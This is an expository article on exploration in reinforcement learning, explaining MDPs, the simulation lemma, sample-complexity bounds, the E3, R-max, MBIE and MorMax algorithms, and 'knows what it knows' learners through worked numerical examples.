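# Knows-what-it-knows models in reinforcement learning: exploring the unknown, avoiding it, or asking about it

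## Acting in an environment whose rules must be learned

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which agents learn to make good decisions "through action and observation alone" (Abel, 2020, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*). The agent tries something, sees what follows and how much reward it gets, and tries again, without being given the right answers. The agent could be a robot, a game-playing program or the controller of a chemical plant.

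Many agents in this setting learn a model that estimates what each action leads to, then use it to plan their actions. Early on, the model is wrong or empty in most places. For each action in each situation, a "knows what it knows" (KWIK) model returns either a prediction that is accurate with high probability or "I don't know". The agent could then seek out the unknown to learn about it, avoid it, or ask somebody about it. Which of these is sensible depends a good deal on whether the agent can recover from a mistake.

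### States, actions and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, define it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each time step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state s′, which the environment draws with probability T(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. The agent has to learn the outcome of each state-action pair, which is one action taken in one state. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 pairs and 40,000 transition probabilities.

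A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value from a state s is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. The discount can also be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the process ends at each step, as Lobel and Parr (2024) do in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. Under this reading, a process with γ = 0.9 lasts ten steps on average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. The optimal policy has the highest value from every state s, written V*(s).

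Some theorems drop the discount and add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) gives the horizon at which a finite sum approximates a discounted one to any chosen accuracy. For γ = 0.9, rewards up to 1 and an accuracy of 0.1, this horizon is 44 steps.

An agent that knew the whole MDP could compute the best policy by dynamic programming, without learning anything. It would calculate the value of each state-action pair as the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and repeat this calculation until the values stopped changing. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the transition probabilities, and often does not know the rewards either. Model-based learning estimates them from experience. In the simplest version, which Strehl and colleagues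 describe, the agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. If it has taken action a in state s twenty times and ended up in s′ on fifteen of them, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.75. The estimated reward is the average of the rewards so far. The agent then plans as though these estimates were correct.

For a pair that the agent has never tried, this recipe gives 0 divided by 0. The designer has to put something there.

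### Why planning on the best guess is not enough

The obvious strategy, acting at every step on the best current estimate, can leave the agent stuck with the worse action. Suppose there is a single state with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so its average reward is 0.8. The agent tries each once, and B gives 0, which happens one time in five. The agent now estimates B's reward as 0 and picks A. Since picking A provides no information about B, the estimate never changes and the agent never tries B again. At γ = 0.9, always picking A gives a total discounted reward of 5, while always picking B would give 8 on average.

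More time does not fix this, because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model. In his example, the agent can stay in its current state or move to the only other one. Staying gives a reward in both states, but a larger one in one of them. A learner that starts out spending most of its time in the lower-reward state learns to stay there, so it visits the other state less and less and has fewer chances to learn about it. Its performance stayed on a long plateau that was not near even a local optimum.

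The usual remedy is to add randomness. An epsilon-greedy agent follows its best guess most of the time and picks an action at random with some small probability. This is enough for the agent with actions A and B, which keeps sampling B until it corrects its estimate of B's average reward, but not when reward depends on a long sequence of correct choices.

The standard counterexample is a chain of n states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent a step along, the other sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after the last state. Until the agent first reaches that reward, it has no evidence that either action is better, so it chooses at random. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the agent needs about 2ⁿ attempts on average, which is roughly a thousand for n = 10, a million for n = 20 and a billion for n = 30. Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement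 Learning* states more generally that greedy choice plus random exploration needs on the order of A^S explorations in a chain of this kind with S states and A actions.

The chain is not hard, though, for an agent that remembers which action sent it back from each state. It would waste at most one attempt per state and get through a chain of twenty within 21 attempts. Random exploration fails because it keeps repeating actions that have already failed.

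Experiments support this arithmetic. *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a test on chains where any mistake fails the attempt, with a budget of 5,000 attempts. A purely random policy solved a chain of length 11 (2¹¹ is 2,048). Epsilon-greedy solved only length 8 because it explores in the same way but less often.

Search time also grows exponentially with the depth of the problem in environments less harsh than a chain with a reset. Whitehead (1991) showed this for problems in which a random move is only somewhat more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. If 55 per cent of the moves that change the distance to the goal increase it, search time grows by a factor of 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for each extra step of depth, which compounds to more than 20,000 over fifty steps. His example is a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at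 random.

These are worst cases. Liu and Brunskill (2018) identified conditions under which choosing actions at random is enough for efficient learning, and some environments meet them, but a designer who does not know the environment cannot count on that. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that, in deterministic goal-seeking tasks, the learner no longer needs exponentially many steps if the designer adds a small penalty for every action or changes the learner's initial values. Either change can make untried actions look better than tried ones, so how well a learner does depends in good part on what it assumes about actions it has not taken.

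### What an accurate model guarantees

The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh's work on exploration, is the main tool for determining how accurate a model must be before it is safe to plan with. Abbeel and Ng's version is convenient because it does not require the model to be accurate everywhere.

Let M be the real environment and M̂ the model, differing only in their transition probabilities. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and the horizon is H steps. Write U_M(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect in M. The distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences, which is the amount of probability that the model puts in the wrong place. Now suppose there is a set of state-action pairs with these properties:

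- for every pair in the set, the model's next-state distribution is within ε of the true one;
- when the agent follows π in the real environment, it stays inside the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − η.

Then

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax.

The ε term comes from model errors that accumulate over the run. At each step the model puts at most ε of the probability in the wrong place, so by the end of the run its forecast of where the agent will be is off by at most Hε. This can change each of the H predicted rewards by at most HεRmax. The η term covers runs that leave the set, where the model may be useless and the error can be as large as the maximum total reward, HRmax.

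With H = 10, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.05, the drift term is 100 × 0.01 = 1 and the term for leaving the set is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the model's estimate is off by at most 1.5 out of a possible 10. If the model estimates the policy's value at 8, the real value is between 6.5 and 9.5. The bound is looser for longer plans. With H = 20 and the same ε and η, it is 5 out of a possible 20.

The drift term is larger than it needs to be. Lobel and Parr derived the exact worst case for a model that is equally accurate on all pairs, by tracking how much the two forecasts still overlap after each step. With the same ε and horizon, their formula gives an error of 0.44, compared with the 1 above. The gap matters more in the discounted setting, where the classical bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a model that misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step has a classical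 error bound of 99 out of a possible 100, which is almost uninformative, while the exact worst case is just under 50. The classical form is still used, for instance in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026).

An agent also uses its model to choose a policy, picking whichever looks best. Lobel and Parr show that the chosen policy's value is below the best policy's by at most twice the evaluation error, so the loss is at most 3 in the worked example. This guarantee requires the model to be accurate for both the chosen policy and the truly best one, so it no longer holds if the best policy includes state-action pairs the agent has never tried.

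The lemma is also useful in reverse. If the model is accurate to within 0.01 on the set, but a policy's real value differs from the model's estimate by more than 1.5, the policy must leave the set in more than 5 per cent of runs. When an estimate is this far off, running the policy therefore gives the agent new data on pairs that the model had wrong. Proofs that such large errors stop after a limited number of tries rely on this.

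### Counting the mistakes

To compare learning agents one needs a measure of how much bad behaviour the learning costs. Kakade proposed counting steps. At each time step t, take the agent's whole strategy as it then stands, including whatever it will go on to learn, and compare its value from the current state s_t with the best possible value from that state. The sample complexity of exploration is the number of time steps on which

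value of the agent's strategy from s_t < V*(s_t) − ε.

An algorithm is PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below some polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The count covers the agent's entire life. Random exploration is not PAC-MDP, because on the chain the count is exponential in the number of states. R-max, which assumes the highest possible value for state-action pairs it has rarely tried, is PAC-MDP.

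Strehl and colleagues point out that the definition limits neither when the agent acts badly nor how badly it acts on those steps. A PAC-MDP agent may behave well for a million steps and then do something disastrous, so long as its total number of bad steps stays within the bound. The definition also compares the agent with V*(s_t), the best it can do from its current state, and Kakade notes that his guarantee covers only the states the agent happens to visit. Once an agent has got itself into a state from which it can reach nothing good, whatever it does there is near-optimal and no longer adds to the count.

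### Two doors

In a small example that combines these ideas, the discount factor is 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the starting state, the agent can stay where it is, for a reward of 0.5 per step, or open one of two doors. Opening a door earns 0 at that step, and the agent cannot return. Every later step gives a reward of 1 behind the left door and 0 behind the right door.

| Choice at the start | Reward at once | Reward on every later step | True value |
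|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 |
| Open the left door | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy opens the left door at once. The agent cannot know this because it has never tried either door, though it has stayed often enough to be sure of the 0.5. Even if it knew that one door was good and the other bad, but not which, picking one at random would be worth 4.5 on average, slightly less than staying.

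By the simulation lemma, the agent's value for staying is accurate, because a policy of staying only visits pairs that the model has right. For a policy that opens a door, η is 1 and the bound is at least as large as the whole range of possible rewards. The counts don't help either, because they are 0 out of 0 for both doors. The agent still needs a number for each door before it can plan, and its behavior depends on which number it uses. An agent that assigns the highest possible value will open one of the doors, an agent that assigns the lowest will stay where it is, and an agent with a mentor could leave the value blank and ask.

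## Marking transitions as known by counting visits

In a small environment, an agent can count its visits n(s,a) to each state-action pair and mark the pair as known once the count reaches a threshold m. The designer has to choose m large enough for the observed frequencies of next states to be close to their true probabilities.

### How many visits are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from its true value. Suppose a pair leads to state s′ with true probability p, and the agent has seen this happen in a fraction p̂ of m tries. Then

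probability that |p̂ − p| > ε ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving gives m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives 185 visits, so m = 200 looks reasonable.

That covers only one transition of one pair, though, and planning needs the whole next-state distribution for every known pair. Strehl and colleagues use a stronger inequality for this. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the absolute differences between the estimated and true distributions of a pair add up to at most

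√( 2[ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′)] / m ).

The 2^S is there because the estimate could be wrong about any set of next states, and the bound has to hold for all these sets at once. Since ln(2^S) is about 0.69 × S, the required m grows in proportion to the number of states. Setting δ′ = δ/(2SA) keeps the total failure probability for the rewards and transitions of all S·A pairs to at most δ.

For 20 states, 4 actions, m = 200 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 0.47. The simulation lemma uses half this sum, so the model may misplace up to 23 per cent of the probability. Over ten steps, Lobel and Parr's exact worst case is then an error of about 6 out of a possible 10. Reducing the misplaced share to 1 per cent takes about 110,000 visits to each state-action pair.

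### E3: two plans and a rule for choosing between them

The first algorithm to use such counts with a polynomial guarantee in general MDPs was E3, short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit". Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe it in full; their first version dates from 1998. Earlier guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit of infinite experience. E3 marks whole states as known, once the agent has tried every action in them often enough. It works as follows:

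1. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there and records the result. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
2. When every action in a state has enough visits, the state joins the known set.
3. On reaching a known state, the agent builds a known-state model. This keeps the estimated transitions between known states and redirects all others to a single extra state, s₀, which has no exit.
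4. It plans twice over the next T steps. For the exploitation plan, s₀ pays nothing, so the plan finds the best return available inside the known set. For the exploration plan, s₀ pays the maximum reward and every other state pays nothing, so the plan looks for a quick way out.
5. If the exploitation plan is worth nearly as much as the best possible policy, the agent follows it. Otherwise it follows the exploration plan.

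One of the two plans always works. If the best policy over T steps earns nearly all its return inside the known set, the exploitation plan can match it. If the exploitation plan falls short by more than α, at least α of the best policy's return must come from runs that leave the set. A single run can earn at most G, the maximum return over T steps, so the best policy leaves with probability at least α/G, and so can the exploration plan. With G = 10 and α = 1, that probability is at least one in ten. These bounds assume the known-state model is exact; estimation errors loosen them slightly.

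Step 5 compares the plan with an optimal value that the agent does not know. Kearns and Singh first supply this value as an input and later remove the need for it. In the discounted case, once the agent has a good exploitation plan, it stops and outputs that plan, since later rewards cannot make up for its early losses.

### R-max: one plan in an optimistic model

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merges the two plans into one. In its model, every unknown state-action pair leads to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward at every step from then on. The agent computes the best plan in this model, follows it, and plans again when another pair becomes known. If exploring looks more valuable than staying with what the agent knows, the best plan leads to an unknown pair, so the agent never has to decide explicitly whether to explore.

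They had games in mind, where an opponent can influence which states the agent reaches, so an agent that decides to explore may be unable to do so. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. Their guarantee concerns average reward and assumes that the agent knows the maximum reward and the mixing time T, which is the number of steps the best policy needs before its average reward settles near its long-run level. An agent that doesn't know T can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn.

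Strehl and colleagues give the discounted version. Write R̂ and T̂ for the estimated rewards and transition probabilities, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking action a in state s. With rewards between 0 and 1,

- Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) if n(s,a) ≥ m, where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′;
- Q(s,a) = 1/(1 − γ) if n(s,a) < m.

The agent always takes the action with the highest Q. It recomputes the values only when a counter reaches m, and its estimates use only the first m outcomes of each pair. A designer who knows a tighter upper limit on some pair's value can use it instead of 1/(1 − γ). The agent then never tries pairs whose limit is clearly below another action's value.

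In the two-door example, each untried door has a value of 10. Staying has a value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, because the agent could open a door on the next step. Since 9.5 is less than 10, the agent opens a door at once.

### Why the exploring comes to an end

Each time the agent takes an unknown state-action pair, that pair's counter goes up by one. When the counter reaches m, the pair becomes known and stays known. Since there are S·A pairs, the agent can take unknown pairs at most S·A·m times in total. With 20 states, 4 actions and m = 200, the limit is 20 × 4 × 200 = 16,000 visits. This limit holds however the environment behaves and in whatever order the visits occur.

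The agent also spends time travelling to unknown pairs, and some attempts to reach them fail. To count the steps on which it acts badly, let τ be the number of steps before it next takes an unknown pair. Until then its plan stays the same. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the model is exact on known pairs, and write Vmax for 1/(1 − γ). The plan's value in the optimistic model is

E[discounted rewards before τ] + E[γ^τ] × Vmax.

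This is at least V*(s), because the optimistic model differs from the real environment only in giving unknown pairs the highest possible value. In the real environment, the agent earns the same rewards before τ and at least zero afterwards. Therefore

real value ≥ V*(s) − E[γ^τ] × Vmax.

If γ is read as the chance that the process continues at each step, E[γ^τ] is the probability that the agent reaches an unknown pair before the process ends. With γ = 0.9, Vmax is 10, so the agent is either within 1 of the best possible value or has at least a one-in-ten chance of reaching an unknown pair. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove the corresponding statement for average reward, whatever the opponent does.

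This also limits the number of bad steps. A visit to an unknown pair contributes 1 to the step when it happens, γ to the step before, γ² to the one before that, and so on, for a total of at most 10. The probabilities therefore sum to at most 16,000 × 10 = 160,000 on average over the agent's lifetime. Each bad step contributes at least 0.1 to this total, so there are at most 1.6 million bad steps on average. Strehl and colleagues' theorem has the same form, but it adds logarithmic factors so that the bound holds with high probability, and it allows for errors in the model.

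This method does not require the agent to be able to return after trying an unknown pair. The agent may go through a one-way door and never be able to try that pair again, leaving its count at 1. A later section discusses this danger. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their result mainly interesting when every state can be reached from every other.

### How the number of mistakes grows with the problem

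In general, the bound on bad steps is S·A·m multiplied by 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), where ε is now the allowed shortfall in value. In the classical analysis of R-max, m is proportional to S/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), which gives the first row of the table. The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors and take Vmax to be 1/(1 − γ).

| Algorithm | Bad steps, at most | If S doubles | If ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
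| R-max | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | × 4 | × 8 |
| MBIE | S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | × 4 | × 8 |
| Delayed Q-learning | SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | × 2 | × 16 |
| MorMax | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | × 2 | × 4 |

Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) has no sharp line between known and unknown. In the version that Strehl, Li and Littman (2006) describe in *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees*, the agent uses its estimates from the first visit onward and adds a bonus of β/√n(s,a) to the reward, where β is a constant the designer sets. The bonus shrinks as the visit count n(s,a) grows. Even so, the best proven rate is the same as for R-max.

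Delayed Q-learning does not build a lasting model. It starts with optimistic values and waits until it has m new outcomes for a state-action pair. It then lowers the pair's value to the average of those outcomes plus a small margin, provided the drop is large enough, and discards the outcomes. Its proof requires S·A accurate values, while the R-max proof requires S²A accurate transition probabilities. Its sample complexity bound is therefore linear in S, but depends more heavily on ε and γ than the R-max bound does.

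This looked odd, because a model should help an agent make better use of its experience. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that the S² is not inherent to learning a model. When the agent plans, it uses a next-state distribution only to compute an average, Σ T̂(s′|s,a)V(s′). This average is a single number between 0 and Vmax. By a Hoeffding-type bound, estimating it to accuracy ε′ takes a number of samples proportional to Vmax²/ε′², and the number of states enters only through a logarithm.

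The bound requires the values V to be fixed before the agent collects the samples, but in R-max the values keep changing as the agent learns. MorMax, Szita and Szepesvári's modified R-max, therefore keeps collecting fresh batches of m outcomes for known pairs. It re-estimates a pair only if the pair's value has dropped noticeably since the last update, which can happen only a limited number of times. They concede that discarding the old batches seems wasteful and may be unnecessary.

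No algorithm can do much better than linear in S. Strehl and colleagues prove a lower bound proportional to (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ), using environments where one action in every state has an average reward of 0.5 + ε. The other actions average 0.5, except that one of them may average 0.5 + 2ε. Finding that action is like finding a slightly biased coin among fair ones, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses per coin, and what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it in the others. The proof assumes that the algorithm chooses actions deterministically and changes its policy only in the state it has just visited. MorMax matches this bound in S, A and ε up to logarithmic factors, but the bound doesn't include the dependence on γ.

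*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) closes that gap for environments in which each action has at most two possible next states, as when an action either succeeds or fails. The upper bound is for a UCRL-style algorithm, which plans with the most favourable model still consistent with the data, and the lower bound applies to every policy. The two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors, so later work can improve the rate in this setting only by such factors.

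Rates in other settings are not directly comparable. An agent that can query a simulator about any state-action pair does not need to travel to it, and Szita and Szepesvári give the number of samples as about SA·Vmax²/(ε²(1 − γ)²). Regret bounds measure the total reward lost compared with the optimal policy, so they reflect the size of mistakes as well as their number. However, they can depend on the environment's diameter, roughly the time needed to get from any state to any other, which a designer may not know in advance.

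### Setting m too low or too high

The values of m in the proofs are too large to use as settings. For 20 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the MorMax formula gives about 310 million outcomes per batch. Brafman and Tennenholtz's original formula, with a mixing time of 10 and an accuracy of 0.1 in average reward, gives 512 billion visits per state-action pair. Szita and Szepesvári note that people use much lower values in practice.

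Strehl and colleagues tested how small m can be in an environment with seven states and six actions. From the start, action j leads to state j with probability 1/j and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. In state j, the agent can collect a reward of 1.5^j, which returns it to the start. Action 6 is the best choice, although it fails five times out of six. The optimal policy needed 9,213 steps to collect a total reward of 15,000, and choosing actions at random needed 90,252. R-max needed 12,129 steps with m = 6, the best setting they found. They tuned m on the task itself, which a designer facing a new environment cannot do.

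With m = 6, there is a 33 per cent chance that action 6 fails on all of its first six tries. R-max then marks the pair as known and worthless and never takes that action there again. With m = 20, the chance that every try fails is under 3 per cent. The mistake does little harm here because action 5 earns only about 22 per cent less per step. This helps to explain why such a low m did well. The mistake would matter much more if the second-best action were poor.

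If m is too low, the model can overrate or underrate a pair, and overrating is much easier to notice. The agent goes to an overrated pair and earns less than the model predicted. When this keeps happening although the agent takes no unknown pairs, the simulation lemma implies that the model is wrong about some pairs marked as known. Standard R-max does not correct these errors, because it ignores every outcome after the first m. When Strehl and colleagues let the model use up to 100 outcomes per pair, R-max with m = 9 needed 11,286 steps. If the model underrates a pair, the agent avoids it and gets no new data about it. Its rewards match the model's predictions, so nothing looks wrong. The designer can find such an error by repeating the run with different random seeds to see whether the agent settles on different policies, or by making the agent retry actions it has given up.

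If m is too high, rewards stay low for a long time while the counters are still rising, even though the estimates have almost stopped changing. With m = 200, R-max could make 7 × 6 × 200 = 8,400 visits to unknown pairs in this environment, nearly as many steps as the optimal policy needs for the whole task. MBIE avoids some of this waste by using its data immediately, and with the larger model it needed 10,135 steps. But it was slower than R-max when its model allowed at most three outcomes per pair. On random environments with 50 states, the two performed almost identically. Most of the 8,400 visits would go to the 36 pairs in the six states that give rewards. All 36 pairs lead back to the start, but an agent that counts each pair separately has to learn this for each one.

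## Choosing a learner that can answer “I don't know”

An agent that generalised from a few of those 36 pairs could predict the rest without visiting them. Visit counts would then no longer show what the agent knows, because an unvisited pair might be fully predictable or not predictable at all. The learner would have to work out which pairs it can predict. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out conditions under which a learner can do this reliably enough for R-max-style exploration, and describes several learners that meet them.

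### The KWIK protocol

The learner starts with a hypothesis class H, which is the set of functions it considers possible. One of them, h*, is the true function, and the learner has to predict h*(x) for whatever input x comes up. In a model of an MDP, the input could be a state, an action and a possible next state, and the output the probability of that transition. A run goes as follows:

1. The learner and the environment both know H, the accuracy ε and the permitted failure probability δ.
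2. The environment picks the true function h* from H.
3. At each step the environment picks an input x. It can base this choice on everything that has happened so far.
4. The learner returns a prediction or "I don't know".
5. If it returns a prediction, this must be within ε of h*(x). A single prediction outside that range makes the whole run a failure.
6. If it returns "I don't know", it gets to observe the outcome. This may be the exact value h*(x) or a noisy version of it, such as one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability h*(x).

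A KWIK learner fails with probability at most δ and returns "I don't know" at most B(ε, δ) times in a run. Its KWIK bound, B, is ideally polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. This assumes that H contains the true function; a later section deals with environments where it does not.

The failure probability applies to the whole run. With δ = 0.05, there is a 95 per cent chance that every prediction is accurate, whether the learner makes a hundred or a million. This is a much stronger guarantee than being right 95 per cent of the time. A learner with an independent 5 per cent chance of error on each prediction would make a hundred predictions without a mistake in only 0.6 per cent of runs.

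Either requirement would be trivial without the other, because a learner could avoid errors by always returning "I don't know" or avoid returning "I don't know" by always guessing.

### Why the inputs have to be adversarial

Li and colleagues compare KWIK with two older frameworks. In PAC learning, the learner first sees a sample of inputs with their correct outputs, and must then be accurate on new inputs from the same source. In mistake-bound learning, the learner must predict from the start and may make only a limited number of mistakes.

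| Framework | Who picks the inputs | When the learner sees the right output | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | A fixed probability distribution | During an initial training period | Errors on later inputs from that distribution |
| Mistake-bound | An adversary | After a mistake | The number of mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After "I don't know" | The number of "I don't know" replies, with no mistakes allowed |

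An agent's inputs don't come from a fixed distribution, because they depend on its policy, which depends on what it has learned. Suppose an agent has spent nearly all its time in one part of the environment. A PAC learner with an error rate of 1 per cent on that experience could be wrong about any state-action pair that makes up less than 1 per cent of it. Planning with the model favours pairs that the model overrates, so the new policy may lead straight to the pairs where the model is wrong. Environments are rarely adversarial, but a guarantee that holds against an adversary covers every possible sequence of inputs, including the one that the agent's own policy produces.

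Mistake-bound learning allows adversarial inputs too, but it relies on the learner finding out when it is wrong. In the earlier example with actions A and B, the agent tried B once, got 0 and never tried it again. A mistake-bound learner that predicts 0 for B keeps its guarantee here, because it is never given B again and so makes no further mistakes. A KWIK learner would still return "I don't know" for B, and the agent could act on that.

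Any KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses whenever it would have returned "I don't know". A mistake-bound learner can be converted into a PAC learner. Neither conversion works in reverse in general, so KWIK is the most demanding of the three. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as a setting where a wrong prediction carries an infinite penalty and abstaining carries a finite one.

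The bound on "I don't know" replies also depends on the agent getting an observation after each one. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) points out that KWIK treats abstaining as a short-term measure, whereas in some applications a classifier should keep abstaining permanently. An agent that avoids everything unknown gets no observations of it, so its learner may return "I don't know" about the same state-action pair forever. The reply is still useful as a warning, but the KWIK bound doesn't limit how long the warnings will continue.

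### Finding the missing cost on a map

Li and colleagues use a small navigation problem to show the difference between fitting data and knowing which predictions the data determine. An agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. Each edge has a vector of three features, and the cost of crossing it is the dot product of this vector with a weight vector w. The agent knows the map and the features but not the weights, which are [1, 2, 0]. For instance, an edge with features [0, 1, 1] costs 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2. The agent observes each edge's cost when crossing it.

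All three paths include four edges with features [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. They differ in the rest:

| Path | Other edges | True cost | Estimated cost with weights [1, 1, 1] | What follows from one trip along the middle path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 | 12 + 2w₃, with w₃ unknown |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 | 14 |

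(Li and colleagues first give the cost of the bottom path as 15, but its edges add up to 14, which is also the figure they use later.)

On its first trip the agent takes the middle path, which has the fewest edges. It learns that [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression can fit these observations perfectly with the weights [1, 1, 1]. With these weights, the middle path has the lowest predicted cost, 13, so the agent takes it again. The costs it observes match its model again, so it never finds out that the top path costs 12.

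The observations imply only that w₁ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2, so any weights of the form [1, 2 − t, t] fit equally well. The top path then has a cost of 12 + 2t, and the agent finds the best path only if its regression happens to give a t below 0.5. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, a common way to break such ties, gives t = 1.

A KWIK learner instead predicts only the costs that follow from the data. Since [0, 1, 1] = [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], an edge with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 under any weights that fit the data. An edge with features [0, 0, 0] must cost 0. The bottom path must therefore cost 14, although the agent has never taken it. But [0, 0, 1] is not a linear combination of the vectors seen so far, so its cost could be anything, and the learner returns "I don't know".

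If the agent assumes that this edge has a cost of 0, the top path appears to have the lowest total cost, so the agent tries it on the second trip. It observes a cost of 0 for [0, 0, 1]. The three observed vectors now determine all three weights, and the agent takes the top path from then on. An agent that assumed a high cost would have stayed on the middle path, like the agent with the regression, but it would have known which cost it didn't know.

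In general, with d features, each trip either follows a cheapest path or reveals the cost of a vector that is not a linear combination of earlier ones. Such a vector can appear at most d times, so the agent takes a path that isn't the cheapest at most d times, however large the map is.

### Learners for exact observations

The simplest KWIK learner is memorisation. It returns "I don't know" the first time it sees an input, stores the answer and repeats it whenever that input comes up again. Its KWIK bound is the number of possible inputs. It needs a finite set of inputs and noise-free observations, and it makes sense when the answer for one input gives no information about the answer for another.

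Enumeration is better when the designer can list the possible hypotheses and the list is short. The learner keeps every hypothesis that agrees with the observations so far. If they all give the same output for a new input, it returns that output. If they disagree, it returns "I don't know", observes the answer and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the KWIK bound is the number of hypotheses minus one.

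Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another customer, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner sees who is in the bar and wants to predict whether there will be a fight. Memorisation might need observations of all 2ⁿ possible groups of customers. Enumeration needs only n(n − 1) hypotheses, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker. With 10 customers that is 90 hypotheses instead of 1,024 groups, and with 20 it is 380 instead of more than a million.

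A single observation often rules out many hypotheses. If three of the ten customers are in the bar and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be one of those three and the peacemaker one of the seven absent, which leaves 21 of the 90 hypotheses. If there is no fight, 69 remain. The bound of n(n − 1) covers the worst case, where each answer rules out only one hypothesis.

Enumeration can require a lot of computing resources even when its KWIK bound is acceptable. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, notes that storing every remaining hypothesis can take exponential memory, though for some classes the learner can keep track of them without listing them.

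Neither method works when the inputs and the hypotheses are both infinite, but the structure of the problem may still allow a small bound on the number of "I don't know" replies. Suppose the output is the distance from the input to a hidden point in the plane, as when a robot gets exact distance readings from a beacon. Three "I don't know" replies are enough. If the beacon is at (3, 4), the learner first returns "I don't know" at (0, 0) and receives a reading of 5, so the beacon lies on a circle of radius 5 around that point. It does the same at (6, 0), where the reading is also 5, and the two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4). The learner can now predict the distance from (10, 0), because both candidates are about 8.1 away. From (0, 8), the distance would be 5 or about 12.4, so it returns "I don't know" a third time, and the reading it receives identifies the beacon's location. In d dimensions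 the bound is d + 1.

This learner can predict correctly for every point on the line through the locations of its first two readings, even while it is unsure where the beacon is. It must also handle an environment that presents only points on that line, perhaps for a very long time. A learner that assumed three readings were always enough to locate the beacon could make mistakes in that environment, because the third reading might add no information.

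A linear function of d features has a KWIK bound of d when observations are exact. The learner checks whether a new input is a linear combination of the inputs it has stored. If so, it combines the stored outputs in the same way, as in the navigation example. Otherwise it returns "I don't know" and adds the new input to its store, which never holds more than d inputs.

### Learners for noisy observations

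Noise makes even the simplest problem take much longer to learn. An agent that could observe a coin's probability of heads directly would need to answer "I don't know" only once. If it sees only individual tosses, it has to average them, and Hoeffding's inequality requires as many tosses as it required visits to estimate a single transition probability. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the coin learner returns "I don't know" 185 times and then returns the observed frequency. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the number to 738. For a die with n sides, which can stand for a state-action pair with n possible next states, Balsubramani gives a bound on this number that grows as (n/ε²) ln(n/δ).

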